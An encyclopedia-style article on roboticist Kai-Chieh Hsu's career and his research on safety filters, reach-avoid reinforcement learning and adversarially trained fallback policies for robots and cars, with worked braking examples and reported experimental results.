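# Kai-Chieh Hsu: career and research on safe robot learning

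## Career, collaborators and the basic ideas of his field

Kai-Chieh Hsu researches safe robot learning. He trains controllers solely to keep a robot safe, and uses them to override the robot's other controllers when danger is near. He received his doctorate from Princeton University in May 2024 and joined Nuro, a self-driving company, that July. His best-known papers, from 2021 to 2024, adapt reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, normally to maximise a sum of rewards) to problems in which a single failure matters more than any amount of good performance. An exact mathematical method for such problems already existed, but the computation it needs grows so fast that it is useless for most real robots, so Hsu looks for approximations that still deserve some trust.

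### Career

Hsu received his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from National Taiwan University in 2019. His undergraduate research was in signal processing. He worked with An-Yeu Wu on reconstructing heart signals from compressed recordings, in which a sensor takes fewer measurements than a full trace needs and software recovers the rest. He also worked with Jean-Fu Kiang on estimating the direction a signal comes from.

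Hsu began his doctorate at Princeton in fall 2019. His adviser, Jaime Fernández Fisac, joined the faculty from the self-driving company Waymo in August 2020, and Hsu entered his group that fall, according to the Safe Robotics Lab, which Fisac directs. Hsu began an internship with NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research group in May 2022 and another at Qualcomm in May 2023. At Qualcomm he worked with Pranav Desai and Stephen Chaves on behaviour planning. Both internships concerned the autonomy stack, the chain of modules in a self-driving car that runs from perception through prediction and planning to control. In September 2022, Princeton gave him a teaching assistant award for developing a new course on intelligent robotic systems.

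Hsu gave three conference talks between October and December 2023, according to the lab's news. One was on the NVIDIA project, and another was on a safety method developed with Peter Ramadge's group at Princeton. The third, shared with Ken Nakamura, was on how several agents come to coordinate, a collaboration with Naomi Leonard. In May 2024, the Safe Robotics Lab announced that he had defended his thesis, *Scaling Full-Stack Safety for Learning-Enabled Robot Autonomy*. In June he received the Hon Hai Technology Award, the Hon Hai Education Foundation's prize for graduate researchers. The prize is worth up to NT$250,000 under the terms in the NTU Graduate School of Advanced Technology's *2026 Hon Hai Technology Award* (2026).

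Hsu joined Nuro as a machine learning research scientist in July 2024 and still held that post in October 2025. The lab's staff page and NVIDIA's *Kai-Chieh Hsu* are out of date and still describe him as a doctoral student. Nuro's main product is the Nuro Driver, a self-driving system. Cole reported in *Ready to Roll* that the company licenses it to carmakers and mobility providers. The chip designer Arm, a Nuro supplier, dates Nuro's robotaxi partnership with Lucid and Uber to July 2025.

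In September 2024, after the move, the Conference on Robot Learning accepted one last Princeton paper, "Gameplay Filters", for an oral presentation. It is about training a robot's safety controller against a simulated adversary. Researchers still cite the Princeton papers. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) cites three of them, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) cites at least two.

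### Collaborators

Fisac co-authored nearly all of Hsu's work. He trained at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research combines control theory, game theory and AI. On his Princeton page, he describes the aim as helping robots reason about their own safety "despite using inevitably flawed models of the world", a phrase that also fairly describes Hsu's thesis.

Hsu's co-authors on his first paper about robot safety also came through the Berkeley connection. One of them, Claire Tomlin, helped build Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the exact method mentioned above, in a series of papers with Ian Mitchell, John Lygeros and others. Another, Vicenç Rubies-Royo, worked with her at Berkeley and shares equal credit with Hsu for the paper, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It presents a way to teach a robot to reach a goal without failing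 on the way.

Anirudha Majumdar runs a lab in Princeton's mechanical engineering department that studies what guarantees one can give about a robot in an unfamiliar environment. He and Allen Ren worked on that question in "Sim-to-Lab-to-Real", a joint project on transferring learned behaviour from simulation to real buildings.

Two fellow students in Fisac's lab matter most for the later work. Duy Phuong Nguyen, who joined in spring 2021, is a co-author of ISAACS, an algorithm that trains a robot and its simulated opponent together, and the first author of "Gameplay Filters". Haimin Hu joined in fall 2020 with a master's degree from the University of Pennsylvania. He wrote a review of the field with Hsu and Fisac. His doctoral research, the subject of AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), dealt with robots that must act safely around people.

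At NVIDIA, Hsu worked with three researchers to define "responsibility" in traffic precisely and build it into a car's prediction and planning modules. Karen Leung had written her Stanford dissertation on using formal methods, which apply logic to prove things about software, to provide safety assurances for robots. Her NVIDIA profile lists safe planning around other road users among her interests. Yuxiao Chen had been a postdoc at Caltech and, by Chen's own account, now works mainly on predicting the paths of other vehicles and planning for several possible futures at once. Marco Pavone directs the group and is also a professor at Stanford, according to NVIDIA's page *Marco Pavone*.

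### A car and a wall

One small example illustrates the ideas that all these people share. A car is driving straight at a wall at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs two seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is 5 metres per second, so it covers 10 metres before it stops.

A car 8 metres from the wall and still at full speed has not yet hit anything, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. Even with the brakes fully on, the car will reach the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 metres per second.

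The *state* of this system consists of the car's distance from the wall and its speed, which are all one needs to predict what happens next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from what the robot observes. The car might have a task policy that drives it to a parking space near the wall and a fallback policy that just brakes. The *failure set* contains the states the car must never enter, here those with a distance below zero. (The wall is treated as a painted line that the car can cross.) The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can keep the car out of the failure set forever. At 10 metres per second, the car must be at least 10 metres from the wall to be in the safe set; at 5 metres per second, 2.5 metres is enough.

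The subject is hard because of the region between the two sets, where the car has not failed yet but will. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that is not in collision but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A robot that only checks whether it has hit something will detect the danger too late to prevent the collision.

From any state in the safe set, at least one action leads to another state in the set. A robot that starts in the set can therefore stay safe forever by choosing such an action at every step, and it never has to look more than one step ahead.

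### Putting a number on safety

A yes-or-no answer, safe or unsafe, is awkward to compute with. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who worked alongside Richard Bellman at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, showed how to replace it with a quantity. When a pursuer chases an evader, that quantity is the closest distance between them during the chase. The evader escapes if this distance stays above the capture radius, so the best strategies for minimizing or maximizing the distance are also the best for capture or escape.

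For the car, the quantity is the smallest distance to the wall that it will ever have if it brakes as well as it can. This is its *value function*: a number for each state whose sign shows whether safety is still possible. In the convention of the review, zero or more means safe and a negative number means doomed. (The 2021 reach-avoid paper turns the sign round, so that zero or less means success.)

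The calculation works backwards from the final state. A car that starts 8 metres from a wall at 10 metres per second and brakes is half a metre from the wall after one second, moving at 5 metres per second. After two seconds it has stopped, 2 metres past the wall's position, so the final state has a value of −2. Each earlier state takes the smaller of its own distance and the value of the next state. The middle state takes the smaller of 0.5 and −2, and the starting state takes the smaller of 8 and −2, so the value is already −2 when the car is still 8 metres away. If the car starts 12 metres away at the same speed, the distances are 12, 4.5 and 2, so the starting value is 2 and the car is safe.

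Written for any robot, the rule is

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \right\}.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $g(x)$ is the present margin from failure (the car's distance), $u$ is the robot's action, and $f$ is the model that gives the next state. The robot picks the action that maximizes the future value. The *disturbance* $d$ is a bounded error between model and reality, such as wind or a slippery road, and the rule always uses the worst possible disturbance.

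Suppose the road is wet and the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, not 5. The stopping distance grows to 12.5 metres, so a car at 11 metres, which was safe on a dry road, no longer counts as safe. If the designer also allows for ice, where the brakes slow the car by 2 metres per second each second, the car needs 25 metres. Setting the bound too wide makes a robot so cautious that it hardly moves, but if the bound is too narrow to include conditions such as ice, the safety guarantee fails when the robot meets them.

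The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure. Hsu, Hu and Fisac think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, because dangerous events on the road are rare and barely affect average statistics. They also argue that a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen, and so does not set an impossible standard of absolute safety, as critics often complain. That seems right, though it makes whoever writes down the conditions responsible for choosing them well.

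### The safety filter

A designer can use the value function to build a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces or changes it if it would make failure unavoidable. Suppose the car's controller acts ten times a second, so at full speed the car covers a metre between decisions. At 11.5 metres from the wall, the task policy proposes to keep going. That would leave the car at 10.5 metres, where it could still stop, so the filter lets the action through. At 10.5 metres, the same action would leave the car at 9.5 metres, with a value of −0.5, so the filter brakes instead and the car stops half a metre short of the wall.

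An ideal filter of this kind intervenes no sooner than it must. Hsu and colleagues conclude that one team can design the task policy without considering safety, another can design the filter without knowing the task, and the combination will still perform as well as any safe controller could. The filter also lets a robot learn a task by trial and error without wrecking itself. However, the ride may be rough, because a task policy that keeps steering towards the wall will keep triggering the brakes, and the car will jerk along the edge of the safe set.

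Some filters use a *rollout* instead of a stored value function. A rollout simulates what happens if a given policy takes over from a given state. In the car example, the filter simulates braking after each proposed action and checks that the car stops in time. How well this works depends on the fallback policy being simulated. If the fallback brakes at half strength, the simulated car needs 20 metres to stop, and the filter intervenes 10 metres earlier than necessary.

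A filter that is too cautious is easy to build but useless. A parked robot, for example, is perfectly safe but does no work. Early self-driving prototypes had a similar problem. When they couldn't find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway, they took the off-ramp instead. The goal is therefore to find the largest safe set, which is difficult to compute.

### The limit of exact computation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the value function by laying a grid over all possible states and applying the backward rule at every point until the values stop changing. The result is exact up to the grid's resolution. Engineers usually compute the function in advance and store it in the robot's memory for the controller to look up.

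For the car and the wall this is trivial. With 100 grid points for distance and 100 for speed, there are 10,000 states. But each new variable multiplies the total by 100. Describing a car that can steer takes two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and perhaps a steering angle. With all five variables, the grid has ten billion points, which take up about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. A sixth variable increases that to four terabytes. A drone that can move and tilt freely has twelve variables, and no computer can handle the resulting $10^{24}$ points.

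Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at "about 5" continuous state variables in 2021, and the review put it at six two years later. The difference hardly matters, because faster hardware or a coarser grid allows one more variable, while a second car on the road adds four or five.

Hsu's research addresses this obstacle, usually by replacing the grid with a neural network that estimates the value of unvisited states from visited ones. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which needs only a simulator, not a set of equations simple enough to solve at every point. The margin $g$ also helps because it is a distance, so the robot can learn from near misses. If the only signal were "crashed" or "did not crash", the robot would learn nothing until it crashed.

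Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards over time, but safety depends on the worst moment. Suppose one car stays 10 metres clear of everything for 99 steps and ends up a metre past the wall on the hundredth, while another stays 3 metres clear throughout. The first car scores higher on the sum of the distances, 989 to 300, but lower on the smallest distance, −1 to 3. Training a network on the smallest value instead of the sum requires a different update rule that still converges.

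Later work applied such training to a larger problem. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses an algorithm from *MAGICS* (2024), another study of learned robot safety, to train safety filters for a touchdown game between robots, with 62 observed quantities and 12 dimensions of action. A grid with 100 points per variable would have $10^{124}$ points over 62 variables. But the theory behind the algorithm guarantees only a local solution, one that no small change improves, and a better one may exist elsewhere. According to the review, neural networks that judge safety by estimated value alone have proved useful in practice, but the filters built on them come with no guarantees.

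## Learning to reach a goal without failing on the way

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues extended this kind of training from robots that only have to stay safe to robots that also have to reach a target. Control theorists call the second requirement *liveness*. The *reach-avoid set* contains the states from which some policy can bring the robot to its target without entering the failure set on the way.

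The reach-avoid set differs from the overlap between the states where the robot can reach the target and the states where it can stay safe. The overlap can include states that don't belong in the reach-avoid set and leave out states that do. A delivery robot behind a glass door can reach its customer by smashing the glass, and it can stay safe by waiting, but it can't do both, so its state is in the overlap but not in the reach-avoid set. A car 8 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 10 metres per second can no longer avoid a crash, so its state is outside the overlap. But if its target is a line 3 metres ahead, it will cross the line before it crashes, which counts as success, so its state is in the reach-avoid set. Success doesn't depend on what happens after arrival, so a designer who cares about that must choose a target where the robot can remain safe.

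### Why a sum of rewards is only a proxy

The usual way to teach both requirements is to reward the robot for arriving and penalise it for crashing. Suppose arriving earns 1 point and each step inside an obstacle loses 0.1. A route that spends one step inside an obstacle and then arrives scores 0.9, while a safe route that never arrives scores 0. Training on the total score therefore favours the route that crashes. A larger penalty fixes this case, but the right size depends on the map.

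Hsu and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that moves upwards at constant speed and can steer only left or right. With a penalty of 1, ordinary reinforcement learning found a decent policy, although its paths often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned far more slowly than their method. On a second map with two thin obstacles, policies trained on sums failed to steer around the obstacles from the region below, even when every training run ended at the first collision. The reach-avoid policy got nearly every starting point right, and the exceptions were near the upper edge of the reach-avoid set.

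The rewards in this comparison were sparse and gave no credit for getting closer to the target. A more carefully designed reward might have narrowed the gap, but someone would have to design it again for the next map. Hsu and colleagues call sums of rewards "only *proxies*" for the property the robot needs, and propose training on the property itself.

### The reach-avoid equation

Their method needs two measurements of each state $s$. The first, $g(s)$, is positive inside the failure set. The second, $l(s)$, is negative inside the target. (These signs are the reverse of those in the braking example, so low values are now good.) The value function satisfies

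$$V(s) = \max\left\{\, g(s),\ \min\left\{\, l(s),\ \min_{u} V(s'_u) \right\} \right\},$$

where $s'_u$ is the state that follows if the robot takes action $u$. The innermost minimum picks the best action. The next one lets the robot count its present position if that is better than anything still to come. The outer maximum makes a present failure override any later success. A value of zero or less means that the robot can reach the target safely.

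Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and repeatedly moves each one towards the right-hand side of such an equation, computed from the estimates for the next state. This is certain to work if the equation is a *contraction*, meaning that each round of updates brings any two sets of estimates closer together. The reach-avoid equation is not a contraction. Consider a robot that stands still outside its target, with $g = -1$ and $l = 2$. Its state never changes, so the equation becomes $V = \max\{-1, \min\{2, V\}\}$, and every number from −1 to 2 solves it. If training starts with an estimate of −1, the algorithm will keep classifying the motionless robot as a success.

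Hsu and colleagues solve this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\left\{ g(s),\ \min\left\{ l(s),\ \min_u V_\gamma(s'_u) \right\} \right\}.$$

One can read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the run ends immediately, which leaves the robot with the score of its present position. For the motionless robot, the only solution is now 2, the correct answer. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so Q-learning on a finite table of states converges, given enough exploration and suitable step sizes. (The paper's Proposition 2, which states this, has a misprint: it takes a maximum over the next action where a minimum belongs.)

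The discounted equation is also conservative. Stopping now is never better for the robot than stopping at the best time, so mixing in the present score can only raise the value, where higher is worse. Suppose state A leads only to B, and B only to the target T. All three are safe, with $g = -1$, and $l$ is 2 at A, 1 at B and −1 at T.

| State | $l$ | No discounting | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
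|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| A | 2 | −1 | −0.52 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, B's value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and A's is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52. The method correctly counts both as able to succeed. With a factor of 0.5, B's value is zero and A's is 1, so the method wrongly leaves A out. It includes A once the factor exceeds about 0.78. Hsu and colleagues prove that raising the factor never removes a state from the computed set and that, under mild conditions, the set approaches the true one as the factor approaches 1.

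A high discount factor slows training. At 0.9, each round removes at least a tenth of the largest error, but at 0.9999, halving the error can take about 6,900 rounds. Hsu and colleagues found that their neural networks learned the value function badly when training started at 0.99, so in several experiments they started at 0.8 and repeatedly halved the gap between the factor and 1.

When the robot only has to avoid failure, discounting errs in the opposite direction. The earlier discounted equation for this problem mixes in the robot's present distance from failure, which makes a doomed robot look safer than it is. The doomed car 8 metres from the wall had distances of 8, 0.5 and −2, with positive values meaning safe. A discount factor of 0.5 gives it a value of about 3.6, which wrongly marks it as safe, while a factor of 0.9 gives about −0.8, which correctly marks it as unsafe.

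*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) removes this distortion by multiplying future margins by the discount instead of mixing in present ones. Multiplying by a positive number can't change a sign, so the doomed car's value stays negative at any discount. However, distant events have less effect on the value. At 0.9 per step, a failure 100 steps away with a margin of −1 contributes only about −0.00003, which a neural network's error could easily exceed. The paper's proofs also treat reaching and avoiding as separate problems, so its method doesn't replace the 2021 equation.

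### Checking the network by simulation

The proofs of convergence and caution hold for an exact table but not for a neural network that estimates it, so Hsu and colleagues measured how often the network's predictions were wrong.

The first test was a simulated car that moved at constant speed and could go straight or turn left or right at a fixed rate. It had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The network wrongly predicted success in 6.6% of cases for a car that turned sharply and 7.9% for one that turned more slowly. These are the dangerous errors, because a filter that relied on the prediction would let the car continue. The opposite error, predicting failure when the learned policy succeeds, occurred in 5.1% and 2.5% of cases, respectively.

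To fix this, the filter treats the network as an "untrusted oracle", ignoring its estimate of success and checking its suggested actions by rollout. This cut the rate of false successes to zero by construction, if the simulator is accurate. False failures remained, at 4.8% and 2.5%.

Networks did worse on harder problems. In Lunar Lander, a standard video-game test with six state variables, the network wrongly predicted success in 20% of cases after five million training updates. The hardest test was a game in which one car tries to reach a target while an identical car tries to catch it. The rate of wrong success predictions there was 23.3% over more than 11 million starting states.

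The game also exposed a weakness in the rollout check. A rollout needs a policy for each car, and the defender's was also learned. Hsu and colleagues took 500 starting states from which the attacker had won in simulation and tried 59,049 sequences of defender moves from each, holding each move for a fixed interval. In 33% of the states, at least one sequence beat the attacker. Some of the winning moves looked odd, such as a turn that took the cars into positions that were rare in the network's training. A defender free to change course at any moment could do at least as well, so 33% may be an underestimate. The rollout's zero false-success rate therefore depends on the simulator modeling both the opponent and the physics correctly.

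### From simulation to real buildings

A robot walking through an unfamiliar kitchen with one camera has no accurate simulator of the kitchen. For this setting, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren, Nguyen, Majumdar and Fisac, 2022) went back to relying on the network's value, but with a safety margin. It then used statistics to bound how often the whole system would succeed in rooms it had never seen, and reports guaranteed success rates of 70% to 90%.

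Training starts with the Sim stage, in simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. The more realistic experiments use 500 of these rooms. The task policy is rewarded for progress towards a goal, and the fallback policy learns from the distance to the nearest obstacle. Both receive only colour images and the distance and direction of the goal. Neither policy can stop the robot. The fallback policy's lowest speed is 0.2 metres per second, so it has to steer away from obstacles.

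The two policies learn together. Early on, the fallback policy chooses many or all of the actions, because it must become competent before it can protect anything. The training program gradually hands control to the task policy and turns on the safety filter. When the filter overrides an action, the program still attributes the result to the action that the task policy proposed. The task policy thus learns what its proposals lead to and stops making unsafe ones. The fallback policy's discount factor also rises from 0.8 towards 1, because this policy uses the avoid-only equation, for which a low factor is too optimistic.

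The task policy has one more input, a list of random numbers that stays fixed during each run. It earns extra reward if an observer could tell from its path which numbers it received, so it learns to take different routes around the furniture for different numbers. Without this reward, the routes became nearly identical, and the robot had fewer collisions in later training but failed more often in new rooms.

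In the Lab stage, the researchers freeze both policies and adjust only the probabilities with which the random numbers are drawn, to favour routes that suit a particular kind of building. The filter is always on. Because they lacked physical test facilities, the researchers simulated this stage too, using up to 2,000 rooms. The Real stage is deployment, with no further training.

The fallback policy takes over when the network predicts that the task policy's action will eventually bring the robot too close to an obstacle. Hsu, Ren and colleagues usually set this limit at 5 or 10 centimetres. In simulated rooms with realistic layouts, the robot succeeded in 67.8% of runs with a limit of 5 centimetres, 78.6% with 10 and 76.2% with 15. In one run with the 15-centimetre limit, the fallback policy steered the robot away from an obstacle and then away from the target, until it was trapped near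 a wall.

They compared this with two earlier methods, SQRL and Recovery RL, which also train a separate safety judge but only on whether the robot crashed. The new judge also learned from near misses and marked wider danger zones around the furniture. Across five kinds of Lab training, it cut safety violations by 4% to 77% relative to earlier methods. In the realistic rooms, it cut them by 23%. Skipping the Sim stage raised violations during Lab training by 11% to 65%, because the fallback policy then started out untrained.

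### What the statistical guarantee promises

The guarantee comes from *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on those it trained on. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In its basic form,

$$R_{\text{new}} \ge R_{\text{lab}} - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{lab}}$ is the average success rate in the Lab rooms and $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected rate in new ones. $P_0$ and $P$ are the distributions of random numbers before and after Lab training, and KL measures how far apart they are. $N$ is the number of Lab rooms, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false, here 1%. Even if Lab training left the distribution unchanged, the deduction would be 6.6 percentage points with 1,000 rooms and 19.5 with 100. The researchers used a slightly tighter version of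 the guarantee, but they still needed hundreds of rooms.

With 1,000 realistic rooms, the method guaranteed a success rate of 70.1% and a collision-free rate of 70.8%. In new simulated rooms, the robot achieved 78.6% and 79.4%. The same statistical method without a safety filter guaranteed only 29.7% success, so the "40%" improvement the paper reports is a gain of 40 percentage points. In simple undecorated rooms, the gain was between 4 and 29 points. The advertised range of 70% to 90% excludes the rooms most densely packed with furniture, where the best guarantee was 62.3%.

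A guaranteed collision-free rate of 70.8% still permits a collision in nearly three runs out of ten. The rate is an average over rooms, so the robot could fail every time in one kitchen. The theorem also assumes that the new rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. That holds for more rooms from the same simulator but may not hold for a real building, though the researchers tried to justify the assumption by using realistic furniture, layouts and robot motion.

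They tried the system on a four-legged robot in ten indoor spaces at Princeton, chosen to match the Lab rooms in difficulty, with three runs in each. The robot reached its goal in 23 of 30 runs and collided in four. In the other three, all in the same room, it did neither because the fallback policy kept steering it away from the middle of the room. After they cut the limit from 10 centimetres to 5, the robot got through. SQRL succeeded in 20 of 30 runs, and the PAC-Bayes method without a filter in 13. The three methods ranked in the same order in simulation. But 30 runs in hand-picked rooms are too few to tell a true success rate of 70% from one of 60%, so they are weak evidence that the guarantee carries over to real buildings.

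### Chance, cost and a single policy

PAC-Bayes bounds the average success rate over many rooms. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of success from a given state when the robot's own motion is partly random. The robot should also use as little energy or effort as possible while keeping that probability above a chosen threshold. The 2021 equation treats the result of each action as known and does not account for energy or effort.

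Their equation has the same nested maximum and minimum, but averages over the possible next states. Every target state scores $-M$ and every failure state scores $M$, however deep inside the set the robot is. If the value $V$ of a state is negative, the probability of success from there is at least $-V/M$. Discounting lowers this bound, sometimes far below the true probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is only 12% for a robot certain to reach the target in 20 steps.

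Pan and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much discounting shrinks the value on successful runs, then dividing the value by that estimate. The corrected value is more useful for training, but it is no longer a guaranteed bound. In simulation, the method reached the goal in 78.5% of runs on a navigation task and 88.7% on a fixed-wing aircraft task. An earlier minimum-cost method, built for motion without randomness, reached the goal in 62.3% and 74.0% of runs with the same amount of training. A simulated one-legged hopper reached its target in 94% of runs with random noise added to its actions.

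Fisac's lab has meanwhile questioned whether the task policy and filter should be separate. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* replaces them with one policy, trained on a value that combines reward and safety. The training algorithm estimates how safe the current policy is and caps the task value at that estimate, so reward beyond the cap doesn't count. It updates the safety estimate faster than the combined value because each depends on the other. For a finite table of states, and under further technical assumptions, the paper proves that the algorithm converges to the best performance any safe policy can achieve.

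In ten of eleven simulated tasks, the single policy earned more reward than a task policy with a conventional filter, often two or three times as much. On a walking task with a speed limit, the single policy scored 1,842 and the filtered policy scored 547. Violations were close to zero throughout, though the filtered policy had slightly fewer in two tasks. An ideal filter should not reduce performance, so these results suggest that learned filters fall well short of ideal, at least when the task policy keeps proposing actions that they override.

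The cap compares rewards with distances, so the proof holds only if the designer multiplies the distances by a large enough number. With rewards of up to 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a safety margin of 0.1, that number is about 1,000, and such large values can make training unstable. The strict guarantee is also lost with neural networks, as it was in 2021. A single policy also has to be retrained for every new task, whereas one filter can guard many task policies.

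## Training against an adversary

A filter can guard many task policies only if its fallback policy works when it takes over. A fallback policy trained in one simulator may fail when the real robot slips or someone pushes it.

Engineers often deal with this by *domain randomisation*, varying friction, wind and other conditions at random during training. This prepares a robot for typical trouble, but random sampling rarely produces the worst case. Six numbers describe a push on a robot's body, three for the force and three for the point where it lands. If a push is dangerous only when each number falls in a particular tenth of its range, one random push in a million is dangerous, and it may take several in a row to knock the robot over.

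The alternative is to train a second policy to look for the dangerous pushes. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) did this in simulation, then added a run-time check that stays valid even if the training went badly.

### The safety game

The game has two players, a controller that picks an action $u$ and a disturbance that picks $d$ from a range the designer sets. The controller loses if the robot ever enters the failure set. The value function follows the rule from the braking example, with its term $\max_{u}\min_{d} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)$, and a value of zero or more again means the robot is safe. Because the minimum over $d$ is inside the maximum over $u$, the disturbance responds to the action the controller has just chosen. The controller therefore needs one policy that works against every disturbance, and gains nothing by guessing the next push correctly.

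Hsu and colleagues train three neural networks for this game. The control policy and the disturbance policy choose the moves, and a *critic* estimates the value of each combination of state, action and disturbance. They first train the control policy with no disturbance, then train the disturbance policy to beat it, and finally train the two together.

Each simulated run starts from a random state. The training program moves the critic's estimates towards the values from a discounted version of the rule. It adjusts the disturbance policy to lower those estimates and, less often, adjusts the control policy to raise them. Since the control policy changes more slowly, the disturbance policy has time to find each version's weaknesses before the next one replaces it.

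A control policy trained only against the latest disturbance policy might lose its ability to beat earlier ones. It could learn to resist pushes from the left, adapt when the disturbance policy switches to the right, and no longer resist pushes from the left. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of saved versions for each side. At intervals, the newest policies play the saved versions of the other side, and the program ranks all versions by how often they win. Once a leaderboard is full, the program drops the lowest-ranked version. The control policy trains against disturbance policies from the leaderboard, and faces the most successful ones most often.

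### Checking a tube of possible paths

The trained policies come with no guarantee. A poor disturbance policy can make a rollout filter approve a fatal action, while a poor control policy only makes the filter too cautious. For the run-time check, Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned control policy but account for every disturbance in the permitted range instead of relying on the learned disturbance policy.

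The filter first plans a path by simulating the robot with no disturbance, taking one step with the task policy's action and then $H$ steps with the fallback policy. It then computes a correction rule that steers the robot back whenever it strays, and works out how far the robot could still stray at each step, which gives a tube around the path. The filter allows the task action only if the whole tube, widened by the size of the robot's body, stays outside the failure set and the corrections stay within the robot's physical limits. If the check fails, the robot follows the last plan that passed.

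The correction rule keeps the tube narrow. Suppose each step can add up to 0.1 metres of error. With no correction, the robot could be 5 metres off its path after 50 steps. If it removes half of the existing error at every step, the error bound grows from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 metres and never exceeds 0.2.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot whose first plan passes will avoid failure for at least $H+1$ steps under any disturbances within their range. Each later plan that passes restarts the count. The proof assumes that the robot knows its own state, that the disturbance range covers all of the model's errors, and that the tube includes the error from approximating the robot's motion with linear equations. In their experiment, they allowed for that last error by widening the disturbance range by 5%, a reasonable margin that has not been proven sufficient.

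The guarantee also lasts only 5.1 seconds with 50 steps of a tenth of a second. If no new plan has passed by then, the robot follows the fallback policy without the guarantee. A designer can make the guarantee permanent by requiring the tube to end in a set of states, such as a standstill, where some simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

### The simulated race car

The test used a small simulated car on a straight road 1.2 metres wide with box-shaped obstacles. The problem had five state variables, which made it just small enough to solve on a grid of about 91 million points. Hsu and colleagues used that solution as a benchmark and as the worst possible opponent.

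Policies trained without disturbances, or with random ones, quickly became less safe as the disturbances grew. The ISAACS policy trained with the largest disturbances came close to the exact solution, but it failed from 10.4% of the sampled states where the exact solution stayed safe. Simulating the control policy against the learned disturbance also misclassified as safe 12% of the states where the policy loses to the true worst case.

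To compare filters, the researchers chose 395 starting states from which the fallback policy survived the worst disturbance but the task policy crashed. The tube filter kept the car safe every time. A filter that simulated a match against the learned disturbance kept it safe 99% of the time, and one that relied on the sign of the critic's estimate did so 94% of the time. Raising the critic's threshold from 0 to 0.05 increased that 94% to 100%, but finding the right threshold takes trial and error, which is hard to do before deployment. Because the fallback policy could survive from every starting state in the test, these rates measure how well each filter times its interventions, not how often a car in an arbitrary state would survive.

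### Replacing the tube with a match

The tube makes the filter cautious because it covers every disturbance at once. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the filter overrode the task policy about five times as often as an exact filter would. The team, which included Wenhao Yu and Jie Tan of Google DeepMind, went back to simulating a single match. The task policy takes the first action, the fallback policy takes the rest, and the learned adversary pushes the robot throughout. The filter allows the task policy's action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance in time without falling first, which is a reach-avoid condition.

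Requiring a stable stance matters when the filter can't look far ahead. In simulation, a filter with this requirement intervened more often when it looked only ten steps ahead, but the robot never fell. With short lookaheads, the robot fell more often with a filter that checked only for falls than with no filter.

The researchers tested the method on two four-legged robots, Ghost Robotics' Spirit S40 and Unitree's Go2, each with 36 state variables. In training, the ground was always flat, and the adversary could push the torso with up to 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. On the real robots, the filter simulated three seconds of motion about 3.5 times a second, using one core of an ordinary processor. An experimenter pulled each robot with a rope as it walked, and the S40 also crossed a slope and two foam mounds. The table shows how many runs ended in a fall.

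| Test | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| S40, rope | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| S40, uneven ground | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Go2, rope | 2 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, the S40 fell only under pulls of more than 50 newtons, but with the critic filter it fell under a pull of 40. On uneven ground, successful runs took an average of 41 seconds with the gameplay filter and 16 without a filter. The unfiltered walking policy was simple and hand-built, so the Go2's factory controller is a more demanding comparison. With that controller, the robot fell in three runs out of ten, only one more than with the gameplay filter. Nguyen and colleagues caution that nobody can repeat a pull by hand exactly, and treat these comparisons as rough.

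They also pulled the S40 with only a fallback policy in control. A policy trained with random pushes failed at 43 newtons from one direction, less than the force it had trained for. The policy trained against the adversary withstood at least 100 newtons from every direction.

### What a learned adversary can't prove

If the simulated robot falls, the adversary has found a sequence of pushes that brings it down, so the alarm is genuine as long as the simulator is accurate. The filter also records the predicted fall, so a designer who finds the robot too cautious can look at the record and decide whether it needs to withstand those pushes. If the simulated robot stays up, a different adversary might still knock it over.

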